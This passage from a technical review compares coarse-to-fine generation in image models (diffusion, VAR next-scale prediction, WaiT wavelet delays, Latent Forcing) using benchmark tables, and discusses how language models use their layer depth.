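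In *WaiT for the Signal*, Lehman Pavasovic, Vallaeys and colleagues (2026) found the same order in a trained network. When they mixed photographs with noise, the finest details carried almost no information until the mixture was a quarter of the way from noise to image, long after the coarse structure had emerged. They saw a similar lag during generation with JiT, a plain transformer that produces pixels at a single resolution. Since both multiscale and single-scale image generators follow this order, comparing them tests whether building it in explicitly helps.

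Dieleman found that the average spectrum of speech and music, unlike that of images, peaks at 300 to 400 hertz instead of falling steadily, so noise does not hide the waves in order from finest to coarsest. Many audio generators work on spectrograms, which are pictures of how loud each pitch is over time. These do have roughly power-law spectra, which fits the idea that coarse-to-fine order helps. But Dieleman thinks diffusion succeeds with images mainly because training can weight each noise level, and so each range of wavelengths, by how much it matters to human vision.

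### Generating all frequencies together

In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) removed the coarse-to-fine order by replacing white noise with noise that has the same spectrum as the data, so that all frequencies emerge at the same rate. They compared this with standard diffusion under two noise schedules, matching the average signal-to-noise ratio at each step. The table gives the FID (lower is better) with 1,000 steps.

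| Images | Schedule | Coarse first | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | Standard | 17.70 | 15.73 |
| | Alternative | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| Faces, 64 pixels wide | Standard | 8.62 | 8.56 |
| | Alternative | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| Churches, 128 pixels wide | Standard | 23.22 | 19.80 |
| | Alternative | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Generating all frequencies together gave the better score in four of the six comparisons. When each method uses its best schedule, the coarse-to-fine order has a clear advantage only for faces. The order also did not always save steps. With 50 steps, the best score on churches was worse with it (29.36) than without it (19.42).

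Leaving the detail until last also has a drawback. White noise swamps the fine waves within a few steps, so the generator has to restore them in a few large steps, each of which assumes that the possible results follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose a detail has a value near +1 or −1 and one step adds noise with a variance of 4. Reversing that step means choosing between two separate values, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. The resulting errors are detectable. Given two numbers that summarise the finest 5% of frequencies, a simple classifier told real images from generated ones 62% of the time for standard diffusion and 52% for the unordered version, where guessing would give 50%.

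Falck and colleagues used noise that no longer imposed a coarse-to-fine order, but their U-Nets still had a pyramid because they shrink and enlarge the image internally. JiT keeps the order but has no pyramid, so neither feature is necessary on its own for good images, at least at these small sizes.

Changing only how long a multiscale generator spends on each scale can also improve its results. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) reports the best results from a schedule that balances coarse structure against fine detail, and its advantage over the baseline grew as the number of steps fell.

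### Next-scale prediction

Autoregressive models generate one element after another, as language models do with words. For images, one first trains an encoder to turn an image into a grid of tokens, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary. Older models predicted these tokens row by row. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VAR, which starts with a single token and then predicts larger and larger maps of tokens. Each map adds what the coarser ones left out, and the model generates all the tokens in a map at once.

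Generating images scale by scale instead of row by row lowered the FID on ImageNet images 256 pixels wide from 18.65 to 5.22. The new model had slightly fewer parameters and generated images about 77 times faster. But the switch also required a new encoder and changed how many tokens the model generates at once. The row-by-row baseline was also weak. A larger version with 1.4 billion parameters improved from 15.78 to 5.20 when its developers kept only the better samples, so much of its poor score may have come from a share of bad samples.

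The gain in speed comes mostly from parallel hardware. Tian and colleagues calculate that generating an n × n grid takes computation proportional to n⁶ row by row and n⁴ scale by scale. The n⁶ figure assumes that the network recomputes all comparisons between tokens at every step. If it stores earlier results, as VAR can, it only compares each new token with those before it, and row-by-row generation also takes computation proportional to n⁴. VAR's remaining advantage is that it takes 10 sequential steps instead of 256.

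The table compares VAR with a cascaded diffusion model and DiT, a single-resolution diffusion transformer, on the same benchmark.

| Model | Parameters | Network runs per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded diffusion | not given | 8,100 | 4.88 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 675 million | 250 | 2.27 |
| VAR, 20 layers | 600 million | 10 | 2.57 |
| VAR, 24 layers | 1.0 billion | 10 | 2.09 |
| VAR, 30 layers | 2.0 billion | 10 | 1.92 |

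At a similar size, DiT had a slightly better score than VAR but took about 90 times as long to produce an image. DiT also trained for 1,400 passes through the data, compared with at most 350 for VAR. The table therefore supports next-scale prediction as a fast method but cannot show that its order gives better images for the same amount of training.

According to *MVAR* (2025), each scale in VAR depends mainly on the one just before it, which is roughly the Markov structure that Lin and colleagues assume. The models in *Markovian Scale Prediction* (2025) build on this kind of short-range dependence and score 2.44 with 623 million parameters and 2.15 with 1.02 billion, close to VAR's results. *Scale-Wise VAR is Secretly Discrete Diffusion* (2025) interprets the Markovian version of VAR as a form of diffusion on tokens, so autoregressive and diffusion generators may be more alike than they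 appear.

### Delaying the fine detail

WaiT, built by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, provides a more controlled test because it adds a coarse-to-fine schedule to an almost unchanged JiT. A Haar wavelet transform splits each image into a coarse version and the fine detail. For the first quarter of the path from noise to image, the network processes only the coarse version, which has a quarter as many tokens. It then adds pure noise in place of the missing detail and denoises both parts together.

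The results depended heavily on how the stages were joined. On 256-pixel ImageNet pictures, a simple two-stage version with an abrupt handover scored 7.51 (lower is better). During training, the fine detail at the handover still carried a faint signal, but during generation it was pure noise. Starting the detail from pure noise in training as well lowered the score to 5.43. Training the coarse stage at every noise level and choosing a better starting point for the detail lowered it to 3.57. If the fine detail isn't delayed, the model is an ordinary JiT, which scored 3.81, much better than the abrupt version and slightly worse than the best one.

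The delay helped more at 512 pixels. The table gives computation in billions of operations. The last column gives the FID for full-resolution crops, which is more sensitive to local detail because the usual FID shrinks large images first.

| Model | Parameters | Computation | FID | FID of crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-L/16 | 462 million | 400 | 2.10 | 4.20 |
| WaiT-H/16 | 956 million | 411 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
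| JiT-H/16 | 956 million | 810 | 1.70 | 3.30 |
| WaiT-G/16 | 2 billion | 914 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| RAE | 1.25 billion | 642 | 1.13 | 1.26 |

At equal computation, WaiT has twice as many parameters as JiT, which could explain its better score. But when the two have the same number of parameters, WaiT still scores better and uses half the computation. The advantage is less consistent with larger patches. With patches 32 pixels wide, three of the four WaiT models had slightly worse FIDs than JiT models of the same size, though they used 35% to 42% less computation.

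The method also works for video, where the wavelets split time as well as space. On a standard collection of short clips, the largest WaiT model scored 0.84 on a video version of the FID, compared with 0.89 for JiT, and used 30% less computation.

These results favour delaying detail until there is an outline to fit it to. This helps partly because the network no longer processes fine waves that are still pure noise, and partly because it handles fewer tokens early on. But RAE, which had the best FID in the comparison, has no pyramid of image resolutions. Its diffusion transformer generates the kind of features produced by a network pre-trained to describe images, and a decoder then turns them into pixels. WaiT did better than RAE on a separate measure of fine texture. As of July 2026, an explicit pyramid was therefore a good way to save computation but was not needed for the best overall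 scores.

### Abstract content before pixels

RAE's success suggests that the order may matter more when the coarse description captures what an image shows instead of just blurring it. *Latent Forcing* (Baade, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested this within a single model, a diffusion transformer trained to generate an image together with a second description of it. The second description was either a smaller copy of the image or features from Data2Vec2 or DINOv2, two networks that learn to describe images without labels. The image and the second description had separate noise levels that varied independently during training, so the network could later generate the two in any order.

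| Second description | Pixels well ahead | Together | Second description ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 copy | 44.5 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Data2Vec2 features | 55.2 | 27.7 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2 features | 55.4 | 24.4 | 18.7 |

Generating the small copy first improved the FID (lower is better) by only 5%, perhaps because diffusion on pixels already determines the long-wavelength structure early. Generating the DINOv2 features first improved the FID by 24%, while generating them last more than doubled it. Each row comes from one trained network, so differences within a row can't be due to the network's size or the features it learned from.

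Baade and colleagues also compared their method, which generates the DINOv2 features first, with a JiT that only learned to imitate those features during training. The FID was 25.18 for plain JiT, 18.60 for the JiT that imitated the features, and 9.76 for the model that generated them first. The gap between the last two narrowed with guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the match to the requested class, and their FIDs were 4.57 and 4.18.

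These experiments are the best evidence here that hierarchy in the data makes generation easier. They support Lin and colleagues' view that data arise from abstract causes, but the useful hierarchy runs from content to appearance. As in the Random Hierarchy Model, averaging neighbours does not recover it. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise notes that the later scales in VAR add facial details and other local cues that make a concept recognisable, so a blurred outline may fix an object's position before its identity.

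*Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) measured when information about an image's class, the outline of its main object and its edges appears during generation. The order differed between pixels and three learned representations, and the representation with the cleanest order also trained fastest. This correlation is only suggestive, because there are just four cases and the representations differ in many other ways.

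### Multiscale structure without renormalisation

Most of this evidence concerns multiscale structure in general, while the RG also requires a repeatable coarse-graining step and a rule for how the parameters change. In Yasuda and Bischoff, the coarse-graining step is repeatable by construction, because coarse-graining by an amount λ and then by λ′ gives the same result as coarse-graining by λ + λ′.

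VAR's token maps do not have this property. The encoder computes the coarsest map from the full description of the image, subtracts that map's contribution and computes the next map from the remainder. As a result, no map is a coarse-graining of the next finer one. WaiT uses a repeatable step, but its main version applies it only once. At 1,024 pixels, a second split raised the saving in computation from 18.5% to 33% and improved local detail, but the FID worsened slightly, from 9.74 to 10.11.

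Neither model tracks how couplings change with scale, so their success does not test this part of the RG. RG flow matching generated better faces than a single-scale flow, but Masuki and Ashida's comparison does not show whether the improvement came from the RG or simply from using multiple scales. Isolating the RG's contribution would require comparing an RG path with another multiscale path, using the same networks, parameters and computation.

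### How language models use their layers

Comparisons between large and small models rarely isolate depth. In VAR, for example, Tian and colleagues set the width to 64 times the number of layers, so doubling the depth multiplies the number of parameters by about eight. The steady improvement from 6 to 30 layers could therefore come from either depth or width.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined 132 language models on a public leaderboard. Deeper models generally performed better, and depth remained a significant predictor of performance after the analysis controlled for other measures of scale. This is still a correlation across models that also differed in their training.

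Csordás and colleagues then looked at what the layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Each layer of a transformer takes in a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds a contribution to it. If the model solves a problem in stages, later layers should depend heavily on what earlier ones have added. They tested this by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the later layers' contributions changed.

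Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of the later computation. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later words, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the current word, but they mostly adjusted the probabilities of candidates the first half had already identified.

The models did not use more layers for harder problems. The later layers had the same influence however many facts a question required the model to chain together. Their influence also did not change with the difficulty of mathematics problems. Each test used only 20 examples per level, but the results go against the prediction that models use more layers for longer hierarchies of inferences.

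In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of the independently trained 14-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up the smaller model corresponded to one halfway up the larger model. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. The match shows that the stages come in a similar order, but it does not rule out new computations within them.

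These findings give little support to the idea that extra layers capture deeper hierarchy, but they don't show that the tasks lack a deep hierarchy. A model that writes out its reasoning can feed an intermediate result back to its first layer through the text, so the whole hierarchy doesn't have to fit into one pass through the network.

Another explanation for why later layers contribute less is the way the network is built and trained. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream grows and each later layer changes its direction less easily. Larger weights could compensate, but most training methods penalise them.

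One possible remedy is to reuse layers, which lets a model take more computing steps without adding different layers. In *Visual Implicit Autoregressive Modeling*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the stack in VAR, an image generator, with a single layer that the model applies repeatedly, moving towards a stable output. Their model reached an FID of 2.16 with 38.4% of VAR's parameters, so much of what a deep stack provides may be repeated computation. The repetition takes place within each scale, so the stable output is not a fixed point of an RG flow.

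Csordás and colleagues found signs of a similar benefit in small language models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. In the few examples they examined, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a transformer that reuses its layers, and in models trained to predict only the answer. On calculations longer than those in training, predicting only the answer rather than the question as well raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and a standard transformer's from 41% to 48%. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce the same use of depth, so the way a model uses its layers may be hard to change after pre-training.
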